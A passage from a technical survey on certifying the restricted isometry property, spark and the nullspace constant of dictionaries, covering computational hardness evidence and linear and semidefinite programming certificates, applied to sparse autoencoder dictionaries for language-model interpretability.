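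If we ignore constants, √m = 48 and m/log n ≈ 237 for a matrix the size of the running example. With k = 50, s is 100, which falls between the two.

The constants matter at this size. In a Gaussian matrix with 2,304 rows, a typical set of 100 columns multiplies some squared length by (1 + √(100/2,304))² ≈ 1.46, so δ₁₀₀ is above the threshold of 0.41 for l1 recovery. Uniqueness, however, requires only the lower inequality. A standard bound on the smallest singular value of a Gaussian matrix, summed over all 10²⁶³ sets of 100 columns, shows that with probability above 99.9% no set shrinks a squared length by a factor of more than about 260. Two 50-sparse codes that both reproduce a signal to within ε are then at most about 32ε apart. A random dictionary of this size therefore almost certainly gives unique 50-sparse codes, even with small errors, but this is difficult to prove for one particular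 matrix.

Deterministic constructions also tend to be limited to a sparsity of about √m. Ding, Kunisky and colleagues (2020), in *The Average-Case Time Complexity of Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property*, name one exception, a construction by Bourgain and colleagues that reaches m^(1/2+ε) for a small constant ε.

### What a certifier has to do

A certifier for restricted isometry takes a matrix D and the numbers s and δ, and outputs yes or no. It must output no for every D that lacks the (s, δ) property, and yes with high probability when D has independent Gaussian entries. Wang, Berthet and Plan (2018), in *Average-case hardness of RIP certification*, relax the second requirement slightly by letting certifiers reject up to a third of random matrices. They note that any other fixed fraction below 1 would give the same results.

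An algorithm that always answers yes is right about almost every Gaussian matrix in this range, but it isn't a certifier, because it also accepts matrices that lack the property. An algorithm that always answers no never wrongly accepts a matrix, but it isn't a certifier either, because it accepts none of the matrices that have the property. Checking every set of s columns avoids both failures, so a certifier exists wherever random matrices have the property. How fast a certifier can be is an open question.

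With a fast certifier, one could also produce good dictionaries by drawing random matrices until it accepted one. If it accepted two thirds of them, this would take 1.5 draws on average.

### Comparing pairs of atoms

Wang and colleagues analyse a simple polynomial-time test. It computes DᵀD, the matrix of inner products between columns, and for Gaussian entries accepts D if every entry of DᵀD − I is at most 14√(log n/m) in absolute value. If D is accepted, the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between any s columns lie within 14s√(log n/m) of 1. This distance is at most δ when m ≥ 196s² log n/δ², so in that range the test never wrongly accepts a matrix. For fixed δ, s can grow to about √(m/log n). Certificates from linear and semidefinite programming have a similar limit.

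With these constants, the theorem gives no guarantee for a matrix the size of the running example when s ≥ 2. The actual inner products give a better result. Among the 134 million pairs of atoms in a random dictionary of this size, the largest absolute cosine is about 0.12. If the atoms have unit length, δₛ is at most 0.12(s − 1), which is below 1 for s up to 9. This proves that k-sparse codes are unique for k up to 4, far short of k = 50.

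### A barrier from dense subgraphs

Wang and colleagues also show that no polynomial-time certifier can do much better in general if a certain graph problem is hard. The problem is to tell whether a random graph on N vertices, with each possible edge present with probability 1/2, has had a dense part hidden in it. The hidden part is a random group of κ vertices with at least a fraction 1/2 + ε of the possible edges between them. No known polynomial-time algorithm does this reliably when κ is smaller than N^(1/2−c) for some constant c > 0, and Wang and colleagues assume that none exists.

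If the hidden part is a complete graph, this is the planted clique problem, which researchers have studied since the 1990s. The assumption here is weaker than the usual one about cliques, so it could still hold if someone found an algorithm that exploited some special feature of cliques.

The reduction turns the graph into a matrix by picking two random groups of vertices, one for the rows and one for the columns. It splits the desired distribution of entries at its median, then draws each entry from the upper half if an edge joins its row and column vertices, and from the lower half otherwise. If the graph has no hidden part, the entries are independent draws from the desired distribution, and the certifier usually accepts.

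If there is a hidden part, about s of the columns have too many large entries in the same s or so rows. Adding these columns with coefficients of 1/√s gives a vector whose squared length is at least 1 + cs²/m for some constant c. This breaks the upper inequality whenever δ is smaller than cs²/m, so the certifier has to reject. Its answer therefore solves the graph problem. (A refinement that averages blocks of the matrix extends the argument to s somewhat above √m.)

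Therefore, for any α < 1, no polynomial-time certifier works throughout the range where m is much larger than s^(1+α) log n/δ². The test on pairs of atoms covers the range with α = 1, so no polynomial-time certifier can do much better. The theorem holds for Gaussian entries, random signs and every other distribution with similarly thin tails.

However, the theorem implies little about unique codes. In the hard cases δ shrinks as the matrix grows, so a fast certifier for δ = 0.4 would not contradict the theorem. The hidden structure also violates only the upper inequality, which does not affect uniqueness. Finally, Ding and colleagues point out that the argument can't show that certification takes longer than about N^(log N) time, because an algorithm can find a dense subgraph in that time.

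### A hidden near-dependence

Ding and colleagues hide a different structure, which violates the lower inequality for any constant δ between 0 and 1. They first draw a vector x with about s/2 nonzero entries, all of the same size and with random signs. They then draw the rows of D from a Gaussian distribution whose variance is reduced only in the direction of x. As a result, D multiplies the squared length of x by only about (1 − δ)/(2(1 + δ)). For δ = 0.41 this factor is 0.21, well below the 0.59 that the lower inequality requires, so the atoms that x uses are nearly dependent.

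Comparing pairs of atoms does not reveal this. For s = 100, x uses about 50 atoms, and the change in the distribution shifts the cosines between them by only about 0.016. The cosine between two atoms in a Gaussian matrix with 2,304 rows is typically larger than that, about 0.021 in absolute value.

A certifier must reject almost all of these planted matrices and accept almost all ordinary Gaussian ones, so it can also tell the two apart. If telling them apart takes a long time, so does certification. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, explains that such arguments can use any planted distribution that violates the property, and that the strongest evidence comes from the one whose structure is hardest to detect.

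Ding and colleagues conclude that certification takes time n^(s²/m), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, for s between √m and m/log n. The time grows from polynomial when s is near √m, where the exponent is about 1, to almost exponential in m when s is near m/log n.

### Low-degree polynomials as a stand-in for algorithms

No current technique can prove a lower bound of this kind for all algorithms, even assuming P ≠ NP. Ding and colleagues instead prove that low-degree polynomials in the input entries, a large class of algorithms, fail.

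For example, one can test for a planted clique by counting the graph's edges or triangles. The number of edges is a polynomial of degree 1 in the variables that record which edges are present, and the number of triangles is a polynomial of degree 3. A polynomial succeeds if its averages on planted and ordinary inputs differ by much more than its typical fluctuations, because comparing its value with a threshold then gives the right answer almost every time.

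The degree serves as a measure of running time. A polynomial of degree t has up to n^O(t) terms, so evaluating it term by term takes time n^O(t). Conversely, low-degree polynomials can approximate many of the best known algorithms for such problems. For instance, one can estimate the largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix by summing the 2j-th powers of all its eigenvalues. This sum is a polynomial in the matrix's entries, and the largest eigenvalue usually dominates it when j is around log n. Wein lists dozens of problems, including restricted isometry certification, in which the degree required matches the best known running time.

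The advantage of polynomials of degree t is the largest ratio between such a polynomial's average on planted inputs and its root-mean-square value on ordinary inputs. If the advantage stays bounded as the inputs grow, no polynomial of that degree can reliably separate planted inputs from ordinary ones.

In this problem, the advantage depends on how much two independently drawn planted vectors overlap. Each has about s/2 nonzero entries in n positions, so on average they share s²/(4n) positions, or 0.15 in the running example. Ding and colleagues use this to bound the squared advantage by a geometric series. The ratio between successive terms is at most about

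(1 − ε)² · (m/n + 4√2 · √(tm/s²) · √(m/n) + 6tm/s²),

where ε is the factor (1 − δ)/(2(1 + δ)) from before. If t grows more slowly than s²/m, the last two terms in the brackets vanish. The ratio then stays below 1, the series converges, and all polynomials of degree t fail.

The result about degrees is a theorem. To get from degrees to running times, Ding and colleagues rely on the low-degree conjecture. Under this conjecture, if polynomials of degree t fail on a natural problem of this kind, so does every algorithm that runs in time n^t, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

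### An algorithm that matches the bound

An earlier algorithm by Koiran and Zouzias achieves this running time. It examines every set of r columns, for some r smaller than s, and uses the result to bound what can happen in sets of s columns. If the atoms have unit length, then

δₛ ≤ (s − 1)/(r − 1) · δᵣ.

The algorithm computes δᵣ exactly and accepts if the right-hand side is at most δ.

The inequality follows from an averaging argument. Let E = DᵀD − I, which has zeros on its diagonal, and let z be a unit vector with nonzero entries on s atoms. Then zᵀEz is a sum over pairs of different atoms. We can restrict z to each group of r of these atoms and add the values of the quadratic form for the restricted vectors. Each pair occurs in C(s−2, r−2) groups, so the total is C(s−2, r−2) · zᵀEz. The absolute value of each group's contribution is at most δᵣ times the squared length of the restricted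 vector, and each atom occurs in C(s−1, r−1) groups, so the absolute value of the total is at most C(s−1, r−1) · δᵣ. Dividing this bound by C(s−2, r−2) gives the factor (s − 1)/(r − 1).

For r = 2 this tests pairs of atoms, as before. Larger groups give better bounds for random matrices because δᵣ grows like √(r log n/m), more slowly than r. The algorithm starts to accept when r reaches about s² log n/(δ²m), and it takes about n^r steps. Koiran and Zouzias proved this for matrices of random signs, and Ding and colleagues remark that minor changes extend it to Gaussian matrices.

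In the running example s²/m is only 4.3, but the logarithmic factor is so large that r has to be about 42, even if the hidden constant is 1 and δ is close to 1. There are about 10¹²⁶ sets of 42 atoms, far too many to check. Smaller searches bring small gains. For example, checking all 7 × 10¹¹ triples would raise the number of atoms certified as independent in a Gaussian dictionary from nine to about twelve, enough for 6-sparse codes.

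### The refuted conjecture

In 2018, Hopkins stated the low-degree conjecture precisely. It concerns ordinary inputs with independent entries and planted distributions that stay the same however the underlying items, such as the vertices of a graph, are relabelled. It also requires algorithms to tolerate noise in a small constant fraction of the planted entries. This condition excludes Gaussian elimination, which solves systems of linear equations modulo 2 that low-degree polynomials cannot, but fails when a few of the equations are wrong.

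*The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) gave the first counterexample to the conjecture, for running times slightly above polynomial. The construction hides an error-correcting code in a random graph. A number of rows of the adjacency matrix, proportional to log n, record points and the values of a secret polynomial at those points, and a random relabelling conceals which rows these are. Any small set of entries looks like independent coin flips, so even tests of degree n^(1−c), for a small constant c, have zero advantage. But an algorithm can try every choice of rows in time n^O(log n) and apply a standard decoding method, which recovers the polynomial even when noise has corrupted most of its values.

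In July 2026, *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) disproved the polynomial-time version too. Mao gives each vertex of a graph a vector of zeros and ones, and uses a random bilinear function of two vertices' vectors to decide whether the vertices share an edge. Every small set of these vectors is linearly independent modulo 2. This spark condition makes every small set of edges look like independent coin flips.

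Mao's test picks a number of anchor vertices proportional to log n and about √n other vertices. It records each other vertex's edges to the anchors as a list of bits, then forms a column from products of these bits. In an ordinary random graph, the columns are almost always linearly independent. In a planted graph, the columns unaffected by noise lie in a space of such low dimension that they must be dependent, and noise in the other columns can't remove that dependence. The test takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

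These results refute the general principle behind the last step of Ding and colleagues' argument. Mao disproved the version that would rule out polynomial-time certifiers beyond √m, and Buhai and colleagues disproved the finer correspondence between degree and time that gives the exponent s²/m. Both counterexamples also have Gaussian versions, so requiring continuous entries would not rescue the principle. Ding and colleagues had already acknowledged that Hopkins's formal conjecture did not quite cover their distributions.

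Neither result gives a faster certifier. Both algorithms exploit an algebraic code hidden in the data, whereas Ding and colleagues hide a vector with random positions and signs and add Gaussian noise. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude algebraic structure that a fast algorithm can still detect after noise is added. Such a conjecture might well apply to restricted isometry, but nobody has found a natural way to state it. Mao also cites a proof by Hsieh and colleagues that a version of the principle holds when every rearrangement of the entries leaves the planted distribution unchanged. That proof doesn't apply here, because moving entries between columns would destroy the near-dependence.

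The theorem about low-degree polynomials still holds, so any certifier that beats its bound will need a different kind of method. How strongly the theorem suggests hardness depends on how hard people have looked for such a certifier. Buhai and colleagues consider decades of failed attempts on planted clique to be perhaps as strong as any evidence of hardness, but they urge significant caution about new and relatively unexplored problems. Restricted isometry certification is not new, but it has been studied much less than planted clique. The refutations of the low-degree conjecture do not affect the lower bound of Wang and colleagues, which does not use the conjecture, but that bound covers only values of δ that tend to zero.

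### Lattice methods and exact dependence

Lattice methods beat low-degree polynomials when there is no noise. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of given vectors, and the LLL (Lenstra, Lenstra and Lovász) algorithm finds fairly short vectors in it. LLL can find an exact linear relation with small whole-number coefficients among the columns of an otherwise random matrix, provided the entries are known to enough digits.

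In Wein's example, a vector with ±1 entries is hidden in a random d-dimensional subspace of n-dimensional space. Low-degree polynomials can find it only if d is well below √n, but LLL succeeds for every d up to n − 1. Guruswami, Hsieh and Raghavendra (2024), in *Certifying Euclidean Sections and Finding Planted Sparse Vectors*, mention a similar result for vectors that also contain zeros. They add that these algorithms fail if noise as small as an inverse power of n perturbs the vector.

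Ding and colleagues plant a vector that is only approximately in the nullspace, so lattice methods don't undermine their evidence about restricted isometry. Their argument doesn't rule out a fast certifier for spark, however, because the planted matrices still have full spark with probability 1 and such a certifier could correctly accept them. Planting an exact dependence would give a relevant test problem for spark, but lattice methods can solve it if all the coefficients have the same size.

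This means there is much less evidence of hardness for spark than for restricted isometry on random matrices. It does not make LLL a certifier for spark, because a certifier also has to exclude dependences with arbitrary real coefficients. The evidence about restricted isometry is more relevant to an SAE, because near-dependence also matters for SAEs.

### Random subspaces without sparse vectors

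Guruswami and colleagues study a similar question using the dictionary's nullspace. For a Gaussian dictionary, the nullspace is a random subspace of dimension d = n − m. If its distortion is at most Δ, the spark is at least n/Δ², so certifying low distortion also certifies high spark. Random subspaces have constant distortion with high probability even when d is a constant fraction of n.

In 2012, Barak and colleagues found a polynomial-time method that certifies constant distortion for random subspaces of dimension d up to about √n. They write the vectors of the subspace as Az, where A is a random n × d matrix. A vector with most of its squared length in a few entries has a large sum of fourth powers, so an upper bound on that sum rules out sparse vectors. The sum is quadratic in the products zᵢzⱼ, and semidefinite programming gives an upper bound on it.

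The method stops working when d reaches √n because of dense vectors. If z is a unit vector parallel to the first row of A, the first entry of Az is about √d and the others are of ordinary size. The fourth power of the first entry is about d², and the fourth powers of the others add up to about n, so the first is larger than the rest combined once d exceeds √n.

Guruswami and colleagues deal with this by setting aside the n^ε largest entries. They check every set of n^ε positions to confirm that no vector in the subspace is concentrated on it, and they bound the fourth powers of the remaining entries with a polynomial that a few large entries can't inflate. The algorithm takes time 2^(n^ε), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, and works for d up to about n^((1+ε)/2). In the running example, d is 14,080 and √n is 128, so n^ε must be about 12,100 and the algorithm is hardly better than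 exhaustive search.

The running example does not need constant distortion, since any distortion below 12.8 implies a spark above 100. *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (2024) shows how to certify a distortion of Δ in quasi-polynomial time for d up to about √n·Δ², ignoring logarithmic factors. For Δ = 12.8 this limit is about 21,000, which is more than 14,080. A Gaussian dictionary of this size may therefore be just within the method's range, though the logarithmic factors could put it just outside. Either way, the method is impractical here because n^(log n) is about 10⁴¹. When d is proportional to n, the method certifies a spark of up to about √n, which is again the square-root barrier.

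A similar limit applies to finding a sparse vector hidden in a random subspace. Guruswami and colleagues report that the best known polynomial-time algorithm, by Cheng Mao and Wein, works when ρd is well below √n, where ρ is the fraction of nonzero entries. In the running example, √n is 128, and ρd is about 9 for a nullspace vector that uses 10 atoms and 86 for one that uses 100. A hidden dependence among 100 atoms is therefore near the limit of what the algorithm can find.

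Gaussian subspaces may not be the hardest random subspaces. Bhattiprolu notes that the worst-case reduction for distortion also suggests a simple family of random subspaces that should be hard. Each is made by applying a sparse random map to a random subspace that contains a hidden vector of ±1 entries, and the family's hardness depends on that vector being difficult to detect. Lattice methods can find the vector when it lies exactly in the subspace, so the assumption is safer when noise is added.

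### Trained dictionaries are not random draws

All this evidence concerns matrices with independent random entries. Wang and colleagues point out that scientists often can't choose their matrix, or at least can't choose a completely random one. Interpretability researchers are in this position, because training fits an SAE's atoms to a language model's activations.

A certifier never accepts a matrix that lacks the property it certifies, so if it accepted a trained dictionary, the proof would be valid. But the guarantee that it will usually accept covers only random matrices. It could reject every trained dictionary, including those that have the property, so a rejection would not show that a dictionary lacks it.

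A certifier that rejects a trained dictionary for restricted isometry may often be correct, because one pair of atoms with a cosine above 0.41 rules out δ₁₀₀ ≤ 0.41. If high coherence is unavoidable in language model activations, trained dictionaries lack the restricted isometry that makes random ones so good, and a faster certifier would not change that. Trained dictionaries could still have a high spark.

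The hardness results don't carry over to trained dictionaries either, because special structure could make the problem easier. For example, if the atoms fell into small groups that spanned mutually orthogonal subspaces, every circuit would lie inside one group, and searching each group separately would find the spark.

Structure could also make a dictionary worse than a random one. The matrices of Ding and colleagues show that about 50 atoms can be nearly dependent with almost no sign of it in their pairwise cosines. The training loss of the Gemma Scope SAEs has no term that directly penalises such near-dependence.

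## Certificates that can be computed in polynomial time

Despite the evidence about random matrices, it may still be possible to prove that a particular trained dictionary is good. The usual tool is a relaxation. The nullspace constant αₖ is a maximum over all nullspace vectors, and it is hard to compute because those vectors can have their large entries in so many different places. A relaxation maximises over a larger set that an efficient algorithm can search, so its maximum is at least αₖ. If that maximum is below 1/2, then αₖ is too, and l1 minimisation recovers every k-sparse code. If it is 0.6, we learn only that αₖ is at most 0.6, which does not settle whether αₖ is below 1/2.

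The hardness theorems imply that, unless P = NP, any polynomial-time test that never accepts a matrix with spark(D) ≤ 2k must reject some matrices with spark(D) > 2k.

### Coherence

The simplest certificate uses Gershgorin's theorem, by which every eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix differs from some diagonal entry by at most the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. The bound holds for the row where the corresponding eigenvector has its largest entry in absolute value. In that row, the eigenvalue minus the diagonal entry equals the sum of the other matrix entries, each multiplied by the ratio of the matching eigenvector entry to the largest one. These ratios are at most 1 in absolute value, which gives the bound.

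Now take any s atoms of unit length. Their matrix of inner products has ones on the diagonal, and its other entries are at most μ in absolute value, so every eigenvalue is at least 1 − (s − 1)μ. Dependent atoms have an eigenvalue of 0, which is possible only if s ≥ 1 + 1/μ. Hence

spark(D) ≥ 1 + 1/μ.

Three unit vectors in a plane at 120° to one another have μ = 1/2 and spark 3, so no bound based on μ alone can be better.

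A coherence of 0.1 gives a spark of at least 11, so every 5-sparse code is unique. The eigenvalue bound also limits how much two codes can differ when reconstruction is inexact. The Gram matrix of any ten atoms has a smallest eigenvalue of at least 0.1, so two 5-sparse codes that both reproduce a signal to within ε are at most 6.3ε apart.

Coherence also certifies l1 recovery up to the same k. If Dv = 0, taking the inner product with atom i shows that |vᵢ| is at most μ times the sum of the other absolute values. Each |vᵢ| is therefore at most μ/(1 + μ) times the sum of all the absolute values, so αₖ ≤ kμ/(1 + μ). This bound is below 1/2 exactly when k < (1 + 1/μ)/2. For μ = 0.1 and k = 5, it is about 0.45.

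Coherence is a weak certificate because it depends only on the worst pair of atoms. If that pair has a cosine of 0.9, the bound on the spark is 2.1, which rounds up to 3 and guarantees uniqueness only for k = 1. This limit applies even to codes that use neither atom, however small the other 134 million cosines in the running example are.

Even a perfectly arranged dictionary has some coherence. The full matrix of inner products, DᵀD, has n ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to n. At most m of them are nonzero, so their squares add up to at least n²/m. The squares of the eigenvalues have the same sum as the squares of the matrix entries, which is at most n + n(n − 1)μ². Rearranging gives the Welch bound:

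μ ≥ √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))).

In the running example this is about 0.0193. The best possible dictionary of that size would have a certified spark of 53, which guarantees uniqueness up to k = 26. Coherence therefore can't prove that 50-sparse codes are unique, no matter which dictionary of this size is used. For a random dictionary, it guarantees uniqueness only up to k = 4.

A refinement called cumulative coherence is less sensitive to a single pair of highly correlated atoms. Let μ₁(t) be the largest sum of absolute cosines between one atom and t others. Sorting each atom's absolute cosines gives μ₁(t) in polynomial time. By Gershgorin's theorem, any t + 1 atoms are linearly independent if μ₁(t) < 1.

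Suppose one pair of atoms has a cosine of 0.9 and all other cosines are at most 0.02. Coherence then certifies only k = 1, although it would certify k = 25 without that pair. But μ₁(5) is at most 0.9 + 4 × 0.02 = 0.98, so any six atoms are independent and every 3-sparse code is unique. The corresponding condition for l1 recovery, μ₁(k − 1) + μ₁(k) < 1, is stricter and may fail at k = 2.

### A linear program for the nullspace constant

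*On Verifiable Sufficient Conditions for Sparse Signal Recovery via ℓ1 Minimization* (Iouditski and Nemirovski, 2008) introduced a stronger certificate, a bound on αₖ computed by linear programming. For any matrix Y of the same shape as D, let Q = I − YᵀD. If v is in the nullspace of D, then Dv = 0, so Qv = v. Therefore v is a weighted sum of the columns of Q, with the entries of v as the weights.

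Let q be the largest sum of the absolute values of k entries in a single column of Q. If the absolute values of v's entries sum to 1, the k largest of them can't sum to more than q. So αₖ ≤ q for every choice of Y, and finding the Y that minimizes q is a linear program.

The matrix Y is the certificate, so someone who doesn't trust the solver can check it by computing Q and adding up the largest entries in each column. In the running example, this takes about 6 × 10¹¹ multiplications, which a graphics card can do in seconds.

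Setting Y = D/(1 + μ) makes every entry of Q at most μ/(1 + μ), which reproduces the coherence bound, so the linear program is never worse than coherence. It can be much better when the cosines are uneven. In the example with one bad pair d₁ and d₂, let the first column of Y be (d₁ − 0.9d₂)/0.19, the second (d₂ − 0.9d₁)/0.19, and every other column the corresponding atom. The first column of Y has an inner product of 1 with d₁, 0 with d₂, and at most 0.2 with any other atom. Each column of Q has at most two entries as large as 0.2, and the rest are at most 0.02, so the six largest add up to at most 0.48. This Y therefore certifies l1 recovery for k = 6, where coherence certified only k = 1.

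For k = 1, the program splits into n separate programs with only m unknowns each. The program for atom i computes aᵢ, the largest share of the absolute sum that this atom can hold in any nullspace vector. Iouditski and Nemirovski show that this value is exact. For larger k, αₖ < 1/2 if the k largest shares sum to less than 1/2. Every k-sparse code is unique if the 2k largest shares sum to less than 1, because the shares of the atoms in a dependent set must sum to at least 1. The shares also show which atoms weaken the guarantee.

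For k ≥ 2 the full program no longer splits. With 256 columns it has about 131,000 constraints, and Iouditski and Nemirovski had to write a special solver for it. In the running example it would have about 540 million constraints and 306 million unknowns. Solving the 16,384 small programs is more practical. For a 512 × 1,024 matrix, Iouditski and Nemirovski needed about 1.5 hours on one core of a 2008 laptop processor, or about 5 seconds per atom. If the time is proportional to the number of constraints times the square of the number of unknowns, the running example would take about 28 minutes per atom, and 320 such cores would finish in a day.

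To see how much the certificates miss, Iouditski and Nemirovski also looked for proofs that l1 recovery fails. They start with a choice of k positions and signs and use a linear program to find the nullspace vector with the largest share of its l1 norm on those positions. They then switch to the positions and signs of that vector's k largest entries in absolute value, and repeat until the share stops growing. A share of at least 1/2 proves that some k-sparse code can't be recovered, so the true limit is below that k. The table gives the largest k that each method certified and the upper bound on the true limit from this search.

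| Matrix | Certified by coherence | Certified by linear programming | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 51 × 256 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Gaussian, 128 × 256 | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| Gaussian, 230 × 256 | 2 | 17 | 41 |
| Random rows of a Hadamard matrix, 128 × 256 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Image blurring, nearly square, 1,024 columns | 0 | 5 | 7 |

The last row is the most encouraging for trained dictionaries. The atoms of a blurring matrix overlap heavily, so coherence certifies nothing, yet the linear program certifies a k within two of the upper bound. The gap is wider for larger Gaussian matrices. At 512 × 1,024, the small programs certified k = 10, and the upper bound was 61.

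The certificate also covers codes that reproduce a signal only approximately. Suppose the true code is k-sparse, the signal contains noise of length at most ε, the columns of Y have length at most b, and q is below 1/2. Iouditski and Nemirovski's theorems then imply that the absolute errors in the recovered code sum to at most 4kbε/(1 − 2q). For a dictionary with μ = 0.1, this bound is about 53ε when k = 4.

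Two extensions are relevant to SAEs. Iouditski and Nemirovski show how to choose a different weight for each coefficient in the ℓ1 sum so that the program certifies a larger k. *Verifiable conditions of ℓ1-recovery of sparse signals with sign restrictions* (2009) develops similar tests for codes with restricted signs, which include the non-negative codes of SAEs.

### Semidefinite programs

A semidefinite program is like a linear program, but its unknowns form a matrix that must have no negative eigenvalues. In *Testing the Nullspace Property using Semidefinite Programming*, d'Aspremont and El Ghaoui use one to bound αₖ. They write αₖ as the maximum of uᵀv, where v is a nullspace vector whose entries have absolute values summing to at most 1, and u has entries between −1 and 1 whose absolute values sum to at most k. The best u has a 1 or −1 at each of the k entries of v that are largest in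 absolute value, and zeros elsewhere.

Both u and v are unknown, so the problem involves products of unknowns. The relaxation replaces these products with three matrices, V for vvᵀ, U for uuᵀ and W for uvᵀ. It maximises the trace of W, the sum of its diagonal entries, subject to the following constraints:

- DVDᵀ = 0;
- the absolute values of the entries sum to at most 1 in V, k² in U and k in W;
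- every entry of U is between −1 and 1;
- the block matrix with V and U on its diagonal, and W and Wᵀ off it, has no negative eigenvalues.

If the matrices came from actual vectors u and v, the block matrix would have rank 1. Dropping the rank requirement makes the problem tractable. Every semidefinite program has a dual, a minimisation problem whose feasible points give upper bounds on the original maximum. A feasible point of the dual with a value below 1/2 therefore certifies that αₖ < 1/2.

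D'Aspremont and El Ghaoui compared this bound with the linear one on 600 matrices with 40 columns and 20 to 32 rows. The semidefinite bound was smaller in 563 cases, but never by more than 0.04. For Gaussian matrices with 20 rows, the median bounds on α₃ were 0.65 and 0.67, so neither method certified k = 3, though both certified k = 2. Both bounds are exact for k = 1.

This small gain requires much more computation. D'Aspremont and El Ghaoui's large-scale algorithm took 10 minutes to show that α₁ < 1/2 for a matrix with 100 columns, and more than 37 hours for one with 500. Its running time grows roughly like n⁴, so the running example would take about 5,000 years on the same machine. That estimate covers only k = 1, where the linear programs give the same answer.

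Semidefinite programs can also bound the restricted isometry constant. d'Aspremont, Bach and El Ghaoui (2007), in *Optimal Solutions for Sparse Principal Component Analysis*, point out that computing this constant amounts to solving two sparse eigenvalue problems, one for each inequality in its definition. Uniqueness depends on the smallest value of zᵀGz over unit vectors z with at most s nonzero entries, where G = DᵀD.

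One relaxation, which d'Aspremont (2009) sets out in lecture slides for the upper inequality, replaces zzᵀ with a matrix X. This matrix must have trace 1, no negative eigenvalues and entries whose absolute values sum to at most s. For the lower inequality, the relaxation minimises the trace of GX. Its certificates are easy to check. Take any symmetric matrix E whose entries are at most e in absolute value. The absolute values of an s-sparse unit vector sum to at most √s, so |zᵀEz| ≤ se, and therefore

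zᵀGz ≥ λ_min(G + E) − se,

where λ_min denotes the smallest eigenvalue. If the right-hand side is positive, any s atoms are independent. For example, let E cancel the off-diagonal entries of G and have μ along its diagonal. Then G + E is (1 + μ) times the identity matrix, and the bound is 1 − (s − 1)μ, the same as Gershgorin's. The semidefinite program searches for the best E, so it is also never worse than coherence.

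Solving this program takes roughly n⁴ steps. D'Aspremont and colleagues developed a different relaxation, which penalizes each nonzero entry instead of fixing their number. The full program is even larger, with n unknown matrices of size n × n. But they found an explicit formula for a feasible point of its dual, which gives a valid bound in about n³ steps. For 16,384 atoms that is about 4 × 10¹² steps, which a computer can easily carry out.

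They tested these bounds for the largest sparse eigenvalue on Gaussian matrices small enough for exhaustive search. The semidefinite programs gave bounds very close to the true values, while the formula that is quicker to compute was less accurate. D'Aspremont and El Ghaoui report that Lee and Bresler also used semidefinite bounds in 2008 to test the restricted isometry conditions on arbitrary matrices. Good results on small matrices don't guarantee accuracy in general. *Approximation Bounds for Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2012) proves that the penalised relaxation is more accurate when its optimal value is higher, but gives no constant approximation ratio.

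Later work mostly reduced the computation required. Tang and Nehorai (2011) define other measures of how well a matrix supports sparse recovery and compute them with a series of linear or second-order cone programs, which are usually easier to solve than semidefinite ones. In *Computable performance guarantees for compressed sensing matrices*, Cho, Mishra and Xu bound the nullspace constant in polynomial time and report far better speed and accuracy than the earlier linear and semidefinite relaxations.

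### A ceiling of order √m

The coherence bound, the linear program and the semidefinite programs with limits on absolute sums all fail at about the same sparsity. Let P be the orthogonal projection matrix onto the nullspace of D, or onto an (n − m)-dimensional subspace of it if D does not have full rank. P weights all directions in that space equally, and its off-diagonal entries are mostly small, so a multiple of P can satisfy the relaxed sparsity constraints even when the nullspace contains no sparse vector.

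For the restricted isometry relaxation, take X = P/(n − m). This matrix has trace 1 and no negative eigenvalues, and the trace of GX is zero because DP = 0. The squares of the entries of P sum to n − m, and so do its diagonal entries. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute values of the entries of X then sum to at most

1 + √(m(n − 1)/(n − m)).

Once s reaches this number, X is an allowed candidate with value zero, so the relaxation can't prove that s atoms are independent. The number is about 1 + √m when n is much larger than m. In the running example it is 52.8, so the relaxation can certify at most 52 atoms as independent, which is enough for k = 26.

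Coherence reaches the same limit when μ equals the Welch bound, its smallest conceivable value, because the expression then equals 1 + 1/μ. The semidefinite program can therefore improve on coherence for dictionaries with uneven cosines, but it can't exceed this limit. Cumulative coherence can't exceed it either, because an inequality of Iouditski and Nemirovski implies that, in any dictionary of this size, some atom's 52 largest cosines sum to at least 52 × 0.0193, which is just over 1.

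The nullspace programs have similar limits. Iouditski and Nemirovski prove that the linear program can't certify any k ≥ 2√(2m) when n ≥ 32m. D'Aspremont and El Ghaoui, following an argument by Nemirovski, show that their program fails at k = √n whenever n ≥ 2m. The running example has only seven atoms per dimension, so the first theorem does not apply to it, and the second rules out certificates only for k ≥ 128.

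The projection P gives a sharper limit at this size. The matrix W = P/28,160 has trace 1/2, and the absolute values of its entries sum to at most 26.4. With suitable multiples of P for V and U, W satisfies all the constraints of the semidefinite program at k = 27, so the program's bound on α₂₇ is at least 1/2. W is also feasible for the dual of the linear program, so that program's bound is at least 1/2 too. Neither program can therefore certify l1 recovery of 27-sparse codes for any dictionary of these dimensions, even after reweighting the coefficients.

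Proving uniqueness alone requires only α₂ₖ < 1, which is slightly easier for the linear program to certify. At k = 50 it still fails unless some diagonal entry of P is below about 0.63. The diagonal entries average 0.86, and all of them can be computed for a given dictionary.

Conversely, Iouditski and Nemirovski show that if D has a small restricted isometry constant for s atoms, the linear program certifies l1 recovery up to a k of order √s. With δ₁₀₀ ≤ 1/4, for example, l1 minimisation recovers every 50-sparse code, and the theorem guarantees a certificate for k = 10. d'Aspremont (2010) reports the same square-root relationship for the semidefinite program.

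D'Aspremont and El Ghaoui left open whether a tractable test could certify sparsity levels above √m, and the low-degree evidence about random matrices suggests that this may be hard. For a dictionary the size of the running example, with about 50 active atoms per code, this limit is roughly half of what is needed.

### Certificates for one signal

Checking one code takes much less computation than checking all k-sparse codes. Suppose z is a code of the signal x = Dz, and let S be the set of atoms it uses. Assume these atoms are linearly independent, which Gaussian elimination can confirm. A dual certificate is a vector y in the signal space whose inner product is 1 with each atom in S that has a positive coefficient, −1 with each atom in S that has a negative coefficient, and strictly between −1 and 1 with every other atom.

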